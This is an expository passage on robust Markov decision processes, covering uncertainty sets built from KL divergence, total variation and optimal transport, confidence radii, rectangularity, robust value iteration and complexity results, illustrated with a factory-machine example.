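$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

Measured by total variation, raising the chance of a crash from one in a million to 1% changes the distribution by 0.01, the same as raising it from 40% to 41%. Measured by KL divergence, the first change is almost 400 times as large as the second. A KL ball of fixed radius therefore gives the adversary little room to make a very rare outcome fairly common.

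If $\hat p(s')$ is zero, the adversary cannot give $s'$ any probability, which is why no finite KL radius could let a slow day break the machine. Any positive $p(s')$ would be divided by zero inside the logarithm, making the divergence infinite. Reversing the arguments removes this restriction. In $D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$, the nominal probabilities are the weights, so an outcome with $\hat p(s')=0$ adds nothing to the sum, and $p$ may give it some probability. The order also matters when both probabilities are positive. If an event has nominal probability 0.05 and the adversary raises it to 0.111, the divergence is 0.030 in the first order and 0.023 in the second.

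Neither measure takes account of how similar two states are. Suppose a simulator without randomness predicts that a hopping robot's torso will be 1.20 m above the ground at the next step, and the real height is 1.19 m. The KL divergence between prediction and reality is infinite. The total variation is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the robot were lying on the floor. *Optimal transport* does take similarity into account:

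$$D_{\text{OT}}(\hat p,p)=\min_{m}\ \sum_{\bar s',\,s'}d(\bar s',s')\;m(\bar s',s').$$

Here $d(\bar s',s')$ is the transport cost per unit of probability moved from the predicted state $\bar s'$ to the state $s'$. A transport plan $m$ lists how much probability moves from each state to each other state, and the minimum is taken over all plans that turn $\hat p$ into $p$. With $d$ equal to the difference in height, the two predictions above are 0.01 m apart. The formula does not divide by $\hat p$, so distributions in the set can give probability to outcomes that have none under the nominal model.

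Herremans and colleagues chose this distance for their planner because it lets them express the radius directly as a change in the state. The full set contains more than the shifts their planner considers, because the radius limits only the average change. At a radius of 1 cm, an adversary may lower the torso by 1 cm every time, or by 10 cm one time in ten.

The designer has to supply $d$, which can be awkward when a state mixes heights, angles and speeds, because it means deciding how many centimetres are as bad as one degree per second. If $d$ is 1 for any two different states, optimal transport reduces to total variation. Optimal transport can also allow physically impossible next states, such as one in which the robot's foot is below the floor, unless $d$ is large for such moves.

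### How large a radius the data support

Grand-Clément describes the uncertainty set as the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. Nilim and El Ghaoui make "plausible" precise with a *likelihood region*. Suppose that $N$ trials of one action in one state produced the next states with frequencies $f(s')$. The log-likelihood of a candidate distribution $p$ is the logarithm of the probability that $p$ gives to these observations, which is $N\sum_{s'}f(s')\log p(s')$. It is highest when $p$ equals $f$. The region keeps every $p$ whose log-likelihood falls short of that maximum by no more than some chosen amount. The shortfall is exactly $N$ times the KL divergence from $f$ to $p$, so the region is a KL ball:

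$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{p:\ D_{\text{KL}}(f\,\|\,p)\le\gamma_{s,a}\right\}.$$

Here $\gamma_{s,a}$ is a radius, not the discount factor. The empirical distribution is the first argument of the divergence, so the region can include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes not yet observed.

To choose the radius, Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest either resampling the data or using a large-sample approximation. The usual approximation is that $2N\,D_{\text{KL}}(f\,\|\,p)$, evaluated at the true $p$, follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of possible next states minus one. For 95% confidence, the designer divides the 95th percentile of this distribution by $2N$ to get the radius. A designer with experience of similar systems can also express that experience as a prior, which acts like adding imaginary observations to the real ones.

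Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in a working paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this kind of region to guarantee a policy's performance. They build a region from a record of past states and actions so that it contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$, and then find the policy with the highest worst-case value over it. By the argument in the previous section, the policy achieves at least that value in the real system with confidence $1-\beta$ or more.

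For the machine, the calculation fits on one line. It has two possible next states, so there is one degree of freedom, and the chi-squared values are 3.84 for 95% and 6.63 for 99%. If 5 of 100 fast days ended in a breakdown, the limits of the 95% region solve

$$2\times100\left[0.05\log\frac{0.05}{p}+0.95\log\frac{0.95}{1-p}\right]=3.84.$$

The upper solution is 0.104. Repeating this for other cases gives the following results.

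| Breakdowns in fast days | Confidence | Radius | Upper limit on $p$ | Worst-case value of "always fast" | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 95% | 0.019 | 0.104 | 10.3 | always fast |
| 5 in 100 | 99% | 0.033 | 0.126 | 9.4 | always slow |
| 2 in 40 | 95% | 0.048 | 0.147 | 8.6 | always slow |

In every row, the estimate of $p$ is 5% and "always slow" is worth 10. With 5 breakdowns in 100 days, the robust policy switches from "always fast" to "always slow" as the confidence level rises past about 97%, and the data don't show whether to choose a level above or below that. If breakdowns continue at the 5% rate, the engineer needs a little over 80 fast days before "always fast" becomes the robust policy at 95% confidence, and a little over 140 at 99%.

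Even the statistical method can decide the outcome. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the chi-squared approximation, and Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, list it as a standard choice. For 5 breakdowns in 100 days, its 95% upper limit is 0.113, just above the switch point, so the robust policy is "always slow". The approximation is at its worst when failures are very rare. After 100 fast days without a breakdown, it gives an upper limit of 0.019, about half the exact limit of 0.036. (A KL ball in the other order, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,f)$, would be worse still, since it would exclude breakdowns altogether.)

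Larger problems have many unknown probabilities, and the guarantee holds only if all of them lie in their regions at once. The standard remedy, which Schnitzer and colleagues also describe, is to divide the permitted chance of error among the probabilities. If the machine's $p$ were one of a thousand unknown probabilities in a factory, 95% confidence overall would require 99.995% confidence for each region. With the same 5 breakdowns in 100 days, the upper limit on $p$ would rise from 0.104 to about 0.19. This is one way a set based on careful statistics can become too large to be useful.

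Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that confidence regions are needlessly conservative uncertainty sets. They use Bayesian inference to choose both the size and the position of the set, and obtain the same kind of guarantee from a set that need not be a confidence region. For the machine, a 95% region misses the true $p$ one time in twenty, but in about half of those cases the true $p$ is below the region, and the machine does better than the guarantee requires. An engineer who cares only about the guaranteed minimum return can therefore drop the lower limit and allow the whole 5% chance of error above the upper limit. For 5 breakdowns in 100 days, this reduces the upper limit from 0.104 to 0.094, with nominally the same 95% guarantee on the return.

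### Why simulated data cannot measure the simulator's error

All of these limits assume that the recorded days came from the same kind of machine that the policy will run. Suppose an engineer gets the data from a simulator instead, and the simulator breaks the machine on 5% of fast days. After 100,000 simulated days, the 95% upper limit is about 0.051, so the engineer knows the simulator's failure probability almost exactly. But if a real machine breaks on 15% of fast days, the true probability is far outside the set, and running the simulator for longer only shrinks the set further around the wrong number. The likelihood region accounts for the error in estimating a probability from a finite number of trials, but not for any difference between the process that generated those trials and the one the policy will face.

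Zhang, Wang and Boedecker list three reasons why training and deployment may differ in robotics. Conditions such as temperature or friction may change after deployment, an estimate from limited experience may be inaccurate, and a simulator may not match the real robot. More data of the same kind reduce only the second error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that the radius of a ball-shaped uncertainty set depends on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation or from a model that is wrong at deployment.

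A designer needs information from the real world to estimate how far a simulator differs from it. A hundred days of running a real machine would almost certainly reveal a 15% failure rate. If trials are dangerous or the real system does not exist yet, the designer may have to use manufacturing tolerances or records from similar systems instead.

Another option, proposed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, is to build the set from mixtures of several models. The designer writes down one complete model for each set of conditions, such as each level of demand in a business, and the adversary mixes them. The more the models differ, the larger the set and the more cautious the robust policy. Instead of choosing a radius, the designer chooses which conditions to include, which is easier to discuss. But how much the models differ from each other need not reflect how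 far they are from reality, since simulators that all omit the same effect may agree very closely.

### Tightening the set with known structure

When real data are scarce, knowing how the probabilities are related can partly make up for the shortage. Suppose the factory machine once had a medium speed, and the engineer knows that it was half as likely to break on a medium day as on a fast day. If old records put the breakdown probability on medium days below 0.05, then $p$ must be below 0.10, even if the records of fast days put it only below 0.126. This tighter bound changes the robust policy from slow to fast without any new data from fast days.

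Schnitzer and colleagues do this on a large scale. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through depends on the rover's position, through known coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$, and on the unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the channels. The usual method estimates a separate interval $[l,u]$ for each transition. Their method turns each interval into a constraint on the shared parameters,

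$$l\le v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2\le u,$$

and keeps only the values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that satisfy all the constraints together. Observations in one place then narrow the set everywhere, even for transitions that never occurred in the data.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested this on standard benchmark problems with 100,000 simulated runs each and an overall confidence of 99.9%. For each set, they computed the lowest and highest value that the truly optimal policy could have. A smaller gap between the two means a tighter set. The baseline already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. These are some of the results for the version they consider the best compromise between tightness and speed.

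| Benchmark | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version (a probability) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, largest version (a probability) | 0.628 to 0.92 | 0.754 to 0.85 |
| Betting game, largest version (a reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, separate intervals give a lower bound of 0, which guarantees nothing. Shared parameters raise the bound to 0.488 from the same data and increase the computation time from 92 to 115 seconds. But on the largest version of a problem with several simultaneous bets, the method reached the two-hour time limit. A faster version that keeps only a separate range for each parameter sometimes gave worse bounds. On one benchmark it gave 16.6 and 5,422, where separate intervals had given 38.4 and 49.3.

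The method relies on the formulas that link the transitions. If they are wrong, the set may be small and exclude the true transition probabilities. Sometimes the error is detectable because no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, so the set is empty. If the formulas are right, the probability of an empty set is at most 0.1% at the confidence level in these tests, so an empty set is strong evidence against them. Schnitzer and colleagues then go back to the separate intervals. But a wrong formula that happens to fit all the intervals would go unnoticed.

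### Giving each direction its own radius

Another way to improve a set is to change its shape. A ball gives the adversary the same room in every direction, though some directions may matter much more than others. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker adjust the set to the policy during training. For each predicted next state, their program calculates how strongly the state's value depends on each physical parameter, and allows more variation in the parameters with the strongest effect. With $\bar w$ for the nominal parameters, $d$ for the normalised vector of these sensitivities and $\alpha$ for the overall size, the set is

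$$\Omega=\left\{\bar w+\alpha\tilde w:\ \lVert\tilde w/d\rVert_2\le1\right\},$$

where the division goes entry by entry. In their illustration, a particle moves towards a target on a surface where friction may differ between the two directions. At one position the sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, which turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 0.8 in one direction and 0.6 in the other.

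They report better performance under changed conditions on a set of simulated control tasks and on a real four-legged robot. But the value function can only show which kinds of friction matter to the policy. The designer must still judge how far the friction might be from its nominal value and set $\alpha$ accordingly. The ellipse in the illustration also has less than half the area of the circle, so a comparison at equal $\alpha$ mixes the effect of shape with that of size.

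For observations, the usual set allows the same maximum error $\epsilon$ in every reading. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show that equal errors in different readings can have very different effects. Their simulated hopping robot scored about 3,548 with correct readings. They then added a constant error of 0.4 to one reading at a time. An error in the torso's angle made no noticeable difference (the score was 3,584), but the score fell to 1,094 when the error was in the torso's height and to 415 when it was in the speed at which the torso turns. The effects differ partly because these readings have different units, so an error of 0.4 is not comparable across them.

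Chen and colleagues therefore let the permitted error $r_i(s)$ differ between readings and between states. Instead of fixing the errors and measuring the damage, they fix the damage. The designer chooses a tolerance $\beta$, the largest acceptable drop in discounted return, and the program looks for the largest set of errors that stays within it:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i(s)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\nu}\bigl[R(\pi)-R(\pi_\nu)\bigr]\le\beta.$$

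Here $\pi_\nu$ is the policy acting on false readings from within the set, and the average is over the states the policy normally visits. Solving this exactly is too hard, so an approximation gives a formula for the errors at each state.

A designer learns much more from the tolerance $\beta$ than from $\epsilon$. On a simulated running robot with $\epsilon=0.10$, a conventionally trained policy lost up to 253.5 of its discounted return of 421.5, while a policy trained with the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues lost only 1.4. With the new sets and $\beta=20$, the largest drops were 17.2 and 4.2 respectively. Across 48 combinations of robot, policy and tolerance, the largest drop found by four ways of choosing false readings was within $\beta$ in 37 cases and within $1.25\beta$ in 41. Some drops were well above $\beta$, and one policy for the hopping robot lost 127.7 with a tolerance of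 40.

So far Chen and colleagues have used these sets only to evaluate finished policies, and they say the effect on training is unknown. The sets depend entirely on what a given policy can withstand. If the height sensor is off by more than the set allows, the policy may lose more than $\beta$ in use, so an engineer still has to compare the permitted errors with the sensors' actual errors.

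## Computing a robust policy exactly in small problems

If a problem has few enough states to list, a program can often compute the robust policy to any desired accuracy without trial-and-error learning. The standard method is dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that could follow. Ordinary dynamic programming averages those values using known probabilities, while the robust version takes the worst average that the uncertainty set allows. This gives the right answer only if the set has a particular structure.

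### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the decision maker follows a policy $\pi$ that takes action $a$ in state $s$. The adversary has to choose a distribution $p$ for tonight's transition and transition probabilities $Q$ for all the later days. If $R_{s'}(\pi,Q)$ is the expected return from tomorrow's state $s'$ onwards, the policy's worst-case value from $s$ is

$$\min_{p,\,Q}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,R_{s'}(\pi,Q)\right].$$

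Only the last term depends on $Q$. If choosing $p$ tonight does not restrict what the adversary can do later, the adversary can minimise that term on its own for each $s'$, and the expression becomes

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\min_{Q}R_{s'}(\pi,Q)\right].$$

Iyengar builds his proof on this step. The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case value from $s'$, and the decision maker does best to make it as high as possible in every $s'$. Write $v(s)$ for the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves from $s$. Then

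$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

For each action, the robust Bellman equation adds the reward to the discounted expected value of the next state under the worst distribution in the set, then picks the action with the highest total. The right-hand side depends only on the current state, so the policy needs no memory. The policy also doesn't need to choose actions at random, because an average of several actions' worst-case values cannot exceed the largest of them.

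For the factory machine with $p$ at most 0.15, the largest $p$ is always the worst, and a broken machine is worth 0. The equation for a working machine is therefore

$$v=\max\{\,2+0.9\times0.85\,v,\ \ 1+0.9\,v\,\}.$$

Its solution is $v=10$, and the best action is to run slow.

### Robust value iteration

With more states, the unknown values appear on both sides of many equations at once. Robust value iteration solves them by repeated substitution:

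1. Guess a value for every state, such as 0.
2. For every state and action, solve the inner problem with the current guesses, which gives one number per action.
3. Replace each state's value with the largest of its numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change, then choose the action with the largest number in each state.

To see why the values converge, take two sets of guesses that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Their averages under any one distribution $p$ also differ by at most $d$, and so do their worst averages. Discounting reduces this gap to at most $\gamma d$, and choosing the best action cannot widen it. A sweep leaves the solution of the equation unchanged, so it multiplies the largest error in any other set of guesses by at most $\gamma$.

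On the machine, a run from 0 goes as follows.

| Sweep | Fast | Slow | New value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | fast |
| 2 | 3.53 | 2.80 | 3.53 | fast |
| 4 | 5.60 | 5.23 | 5.60 | fast |
| 7 | 7.21 | 7.12 | 7.21 | fast |
| 8 | 7.51 | 7.49 | 7.51 | fast |
| 9 | 7.75 | 7.76 | 7.76 | slow |
| 20 | 9.05 | 9.30 | 9.30 | slow |
| 46 | 9.61 | 9.95 | 9.95 | slow |

The program selects fast for the first eight sweeps and slow from the ninth, and the value tends to 10. The early choices are correct for a shorter problem, because the value after $k$ sweeps is the best guaranteed return when only $k$ days remain and the machine is worthless afterwards. With eight or fewer days left, future income is too small to be worth protecting by choosing slow.

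Stopping after eight sweeps gives the fast policy, whose worst-case value in the original problem is 8.51. Under Nilim and El Ghaoui's stopping rule, a designer who wants a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best runs the program until no value changes by as much as $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/2\gamma$ in a sweep. For $\epsilon=0.1$ that threshold is about 0.0056, and the run ends after sweep 46. The policy is correct from the ninth sweep on, but the program has no general way to detect this.

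### What rectangularity assumes

The derivation assumed that the adversary's choice in one place never limits its choice in another. A set is *rectangular by state and action* if it consists of every combination of permitted distributions:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ is *rectangular by state* if $\mathcal{P}=\prod_s\mathcal{P}_s$, where each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains one distribution per action. The adversary can still choose independently in each state, but the distributions for different actions within a state may depend on the same unknown.

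In the corridor with two doors, exactly one door leads to the reward, so the uncertainty set links the outcomes of the two actions. The set is rectangular by state, because transitions are uncertain only in the state with the doors, but it is not rectangular by state and action. If the designer ignored this link, the adversary could put an empty room behind both doors, and the guaranteed return would be 0.

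Suppose instead that the set keeps the tie but also includes every mixture of the two arrangements, so that on each visit the left door leads to the reward with an unknown probability $p$ and the right door with probability $1-p$. A policy that always picks the same door guarantees nothing, since the adversary can make that door the wrong one. Choosing by coin toss on every visit guarantees 2.37. Memory can't improve on this, because the adversary can set $p$ to one half, which makes both doors equally likely to lead to the reward whatever happened on earlier visits. When the set contained only the two pure arrangements, memory raised the guarantee to 4.29.

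Grand-Clément proves the general result. If a set is rectangular by state, convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and closed, some memoryless policy is optimal, but it may have to randomise. The Bellman equation then needs a small game in each state:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

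The best policy's action probabilities can be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half, the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 73%. That guarantees about 0.85, while a policy that always takes the same action guarantees 0. The best policy never needs to mix more actions in a state than one plus the number of independent unknowns in that state, so one unknown probability calls for at most two actions.

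### When several states share one unknown

Iyengar warns that rectangularity "is not always appropriate" and is particularly troublesome in problems with no end date. A rectangular adversary may pick a new distribution each time the system returns to a state, so the model leaves out the decision maker's ability to learn a quantity that is really fixed. Iyengar shows that this matters little if the decision maker uses only policies that ignore the past.

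That restriction doesn't help when different states depend on the same unknown. Suppose the factory machine alternates between cold days and warm days, and nobody knows how thick its oil is. Thick oil causes breakdowns on cold days, and thin oil causes them on warm days. Running the machine fast breaks it with probability $p$ on a cold day and $0.15-p$ on a warm one, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 0.15. The rewards and discount factor are as before.

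A rectangular set has to allow 0.15 on cold days and 0.15 on warm days together, which no oil can produce. Its robust policy is the familiar one, slow every day with a guaranteed 10, because it puts the worst case of running fast at 8.51. With the real set, the value of "always fast" from a cold day is

$$V=\frac{2+1.8\,(1-p)}{1-0.81\,(1-p)(0.85+p)},$$

which is lowest at $p=0.15$, where it equals 11.33. By symmetry, the worst case from a warm day is also 11.33. The rectangular answer is therefore too pessimistic about running fast by almost 3, and it recommends the wrong policy. Even "always fast" isn't the best that the operator can do. A single lottery before the first (cold) day, with a 13% chance of running slow on all cold days and fast on all warm ones, and otherwise fast every day, raises the guarantee to about 11.8.

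Robust value iteration shows no sign of the problem here. The convergence argument above does not use rectangularity, so the values still converge, in this case to 10. But each sweep considers one state at a time and cannot enforce a link between two states. The program therefore solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the real uncertainty set. Its answer is a valid lower bound on what the operator can guarantee, but the bound may be loose.

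### What becomes hard without rectangularity

Grand-Clément proves that if the equation for sets rectangular by state gives the right value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution, then the uncertainty set must be rectangular by state once all mixtures of its members are included. The equation may still give the right value for a non-rectangular set under some particular rewards.

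For general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Grand-Clément's proof uses the problem of deciding whether a map of $n$ towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the robust version, the towns are the states, and a traveller with no decisions to make earns 1 on each visit to the home town and nothing elsewhere. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads *into* each town must also add up to 1.

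The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. Under the extra condition, the average time between visits home can never be more than $n$ days. The return is lowest when every absence lasts exactly $n$ days, and is then

$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

The adversary can achieve this only if the map has a complete tour. For four towns and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case value is 2.91 if there is a tour and higher if there isn't. A fast method for computing worst-case values would therefore also quickly show whether a tour exists. The condition on incoming roads makes the problem hard because it links the choices in different towns. Without it, the adversary could steer the traveller into any loop that misses home, and dynamic programming would find the worst case easily.

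Policies also become more complicated. The best one may depend on the past, as in the corridor example, and on how nature draws the starting state. Discounting limits this complexity if the designer accepts a small loss. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after day 44 are together worth less than 0.1 today, so from then on the policy no longer needs to depend on the past. Until then, it may need a separate decision for each possible history.

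### Structured sets that remain solvable

Some sets allow links between states and still permit exact computation. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study sets built from *factors*. Each transition distribution is a blend of a few underlying distributions $w_1,\dots,w_r$:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w_i.$$

The designer knows the weights $u_{s,a}(i)$, and the adversary picks each factor $w_i$ from its own set. Suppose the factory machine overheats on 30% of fast days and 5% of slow days, and the only unknown is how often an overheated machine breaks. That unknown then affects the breakdown risk at both speeds. Goyal and Grand-Clement gave an efficient algorithm for such sets and showed that some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomisation. They described the sets as much less conservative than rectangular ones. In their two numerical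 examples, the resulting policy earned more in the nominal environment than the robust policy for a set rectangular by state.

Grand-Clément's 2026 notes qualify this considerably. The algorithm requires rewards that do not vary with the next state. Any memoryless policy then has exactly the same worst-case value under the factor-based set as under the smallest set that contains it and is rectangular by state and action, because the same next states are bad whatever the current state and action. For example, if the worst case on fast days is that overheated machines break, the same is true on slow days, so requiring the adversary to be consistent does not limit the harm it can do. If a factor-based set gives a less cautious policy than some other rectangular set, the difference must therefore come from how much each set allows for individual states and actions, not from how the factors link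 them.

The oil example is different because the worst oil on cold days is not the worst on warm days. Such conflicts make a link worth modelling, but dynamic programming cannot handle them. If rewards depend on the next state, conflicts can also arise in factor-based sets. Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may then need memory and that evaluating a policy is NP-hard, even with a single factor.

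Another kind of uncertainty set limits how often the environment may depart from the nominal model. In the version that Grand-Clément calls "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", the adversary may deviate at most $k$ times during a run, and the decision maker can see how many deviations have happened. The program treats the number of deviations left, $j$, as part of the state. At each step the adversary either follows the nominal model, which leaves $j$ unchanged, or deviates, which reduces $j$ by one.

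For the machine, let the nominal $p$ be 0.05 and let the adversary raise it to 0.15 on at most $k$ fast days. With no deviations left, the fast policy is worth 13.79. With $j$ left, the value $V_j$ satisfies

$$V_j=\max\Bigl\{\,2+0.9\,\min\bigl(0.95\,V_j,\ 0.85\,V_{j-1}\bigr),\ \ 1+0.9\,V_j\Bigr\}.$$

| Bad days the adversary has left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
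| Guaranteed return | 13.79 | 12.55 | 11.60 | 10.88 | 10.32 | 10 |
| Best speed | fast | fast | fast | fast | fast | slow |

An engineer who expects at most four bad days can therefore run the machine fast, although the robust choice under the rectangular set, which allows $p$ up to 0.15 every day, is to run it slowly. The best policy may require keeping track of at most one small number.

The assumption that the decision maker can see the deviations is demanding. Grand-Clément calls it a significant departure from the usual model, in which the decision maker sees only states. On the factory floor, a day with a 15% risk of a breakdown looks just like a day with a 5% risk if nothing breaks. The assumption is more plausible when the deviation has a visible cause, such as a heatwave. A generalisation known as *k-rectangularity* also covers links between states in problems where the system visits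 each state at most once, but it too lets the decision maker see the adversary's past choices.

### Solving the inner problem for a KL set

Every sweep of value iteration solves one inner problem for each state and action, so the method is practical only if these problems can be solved quickly. For a KL ball of radius $\rho$, the inner problem is to minimise $\sum p(s')V(s')$ over all distributions $p$ with $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\rho$. With a thousand possible next states, this problem has a thousand unknowns, but duality reduces it to a problem with one unknown.

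The idea is to replace the limit on divergence with a price. For a price $\beta>0$ per unit of divergence, consider

$$\min_p\ \sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')+\beta\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)-\rho\right].$$

For any $p$ inside the ball, the bracket is zero or negative, so this minimum is never higher than the answer to the original problem. It is also easy to compute. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

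$$p_\beta(s')=\frac{\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}}{\sum_{x}\hat p(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\beta}},$$

which shifts probability towards next states with low values. Substituting this back gives the formula that Kim and Sreenath use to train their value network, a function of $\beta$ alone:

$$g(\beta)=-\beta\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}-\beta\rho.$$

Because the original problem is convex, the highest value of $g$ equals the worst-case average exactly.

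For example, a machine has a nominal breakdown probability $p$ of 0.05, the radius is 0.0702, and the current value estimates are 10 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. Multipliers of 4, 8 and 16 give $g=7.94$, 8.50 and 8.20. $g$ peaks at a multiplier of about 8.27, where the machine breaks with probability 0.15 under the shifted distribution and the average value is 8.5. Every multiplier gives a number at or below the true minimum, so a search that stops early can only underestimate that minimum.

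The function $g$ has a single peak, so a program can find it by bisection, which halves the interval of possible prices at each step. Nilim and El Ghaoui report a worst-case cost of

$$O\left(n\log\frac{v_{\max}}{\delta}\right)$$

for each inner problem, where $n$ is the number of states, $v_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the values and $\delta$ is the accuracy. (The notation $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors.) An ordinary average over $n$ states already takes about $n$ multiplications, so robustness adds only the logarithm. With values up to 20 and an accuracy of 0.001, the logarithm to base 2 is about 14. For the whole of value iteration, they put the extra factor at $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the final policy. They also treat the KL ball with its arguments in the other order, the one that comes from a likelihood region, and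 it reduces to a search over one variable at the same cost.

### Exact answers for other distances

Value iteration approaches the answer but may never reach it. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, ask when an algorithm can find the exact one efficiently. Their sets limit the $L_p$ distance between distributions:

$$\Bigl(\sum_{s'}\left|p(s')-\hat p(s')\right|^{q}\Bigr)^{1/q}\le\delta_{s,a}.$$

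This section uses $q$ for the exponent because $p$ denotes the distribution. For $q=1$ the distance is twice the total variation, for $q=2$ it is the straight-line distance, and for $q=\infty$ it is the largest change in any single probability. The analysis assumes that the algorithm is given the nominal model and every radius, that the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, and that the discount factor stays fixed as problems grow.

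Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its exact worst-case value, switches to better actions where there are any, and repeats. On the machine with $p$ at most 0.15, the fast policy has a worst-case value of 8.51. One slow day followed by the fast policy is worth 8.66, so the algorithm switches to the slow policy. That policy has a value of 10, and running fast for one day before returning to it would give 9.65, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer after evaluating two policies.

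Asadi and colleagues prove that this method is *strongly polynomial* for $q=1$ and $q=\infty$, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps has a polynomial bound in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. This result improves on an earlier bound for $q=\infty$ and is new for $q=1$. For every whole number $q \ge 2$, they prove that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of $q$-th roots of whole numbers reaches a given threshold. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm for deciding this, even for square roots.

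The difference comes from the shape of the sets. For $q=1$, the adversary moves $\delta/2$ of probability from the best next states to the worst, which takes only sorting and addition to compute. For $q=2$, the set is a ball. If it fits inside the range of valid probabilities, the worst average is $\hat p\cdot V-\delta\,\lVert V-\bar V\rVert_2$, where $\bar V$ is the plain average of the values, and computing the norm requires a square root. The hardness lies in comparing sums with such roots exactly. Value iteration still works with any of these distances if an accuracy of, say, 0.001 is enough.

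### How many samples a KL set needs

So far the nominal model has been known. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, it is unknown, but the learner can draw next states from it for any state and action. The paper assumes that the designer has chosen the radius, that the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner estimates the nominal model from the samples, puts a KL ball around each estimated next-state distribution, and runs robust value iteration.

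Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of access needs about

$$N_0=\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The robust requirement also depends on $p_\wedge$, the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. For a radius $\rho$ below 1, the new upper bound is

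$$N_0\left(1+\min\Bigl\{e^{\rho/p_\wedge},\ \frac{\sqrt\rho}{p_\wedge},\ \frac1{p_\wedge}\Bigr\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

When the radius is smaller than both $p_\wedge$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, learning a robust policy takes no more samples than ordinary learning, up to the omitted factors. For the machine, with $p_\wedge=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the radius must be below 0.01. At the radius of 0.0702 from the example above, the bracket is about 7.7. The extra samples are needed to estimate rare events, because a KL adversary makes rare bad outcomes more common, so errors in estimating them affect the answer more.

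Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_\wedge)$, the adversary can make any possible outcome certain. The learner then only has to find out which outcomes are possible, and seeing each one once is enough, so the number of samples required becomes roughly $|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|/p_\wedge$, however small $\epsilon$ is.

For every radius, the paper also proves a lower bound that no algorithm can beat. The lower bounds match the upper bounds for small and very large radii. For radii in between, the two can differ by a factor of up to $\max\{1/(1-\gamma),\ (1-\gamma)/p_\wedge\}$, which is 10 for the machine.

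## Training a neural policy against a learned adversary

Robust value iteration stores a value for every state, and each sweep solves an inner problem for every state and action. The simulated hopping robot in Pinto and colleagues' experiments has a state of 11 numbers. Dividing each number into only ten levels gives $10^{11}$ states. A program that handles a million states per second would need 28 hours for one sweep, even with a single action per state. For the half-cheetah, whose state has 17 numbers, one sweep would take about 3,000 years.

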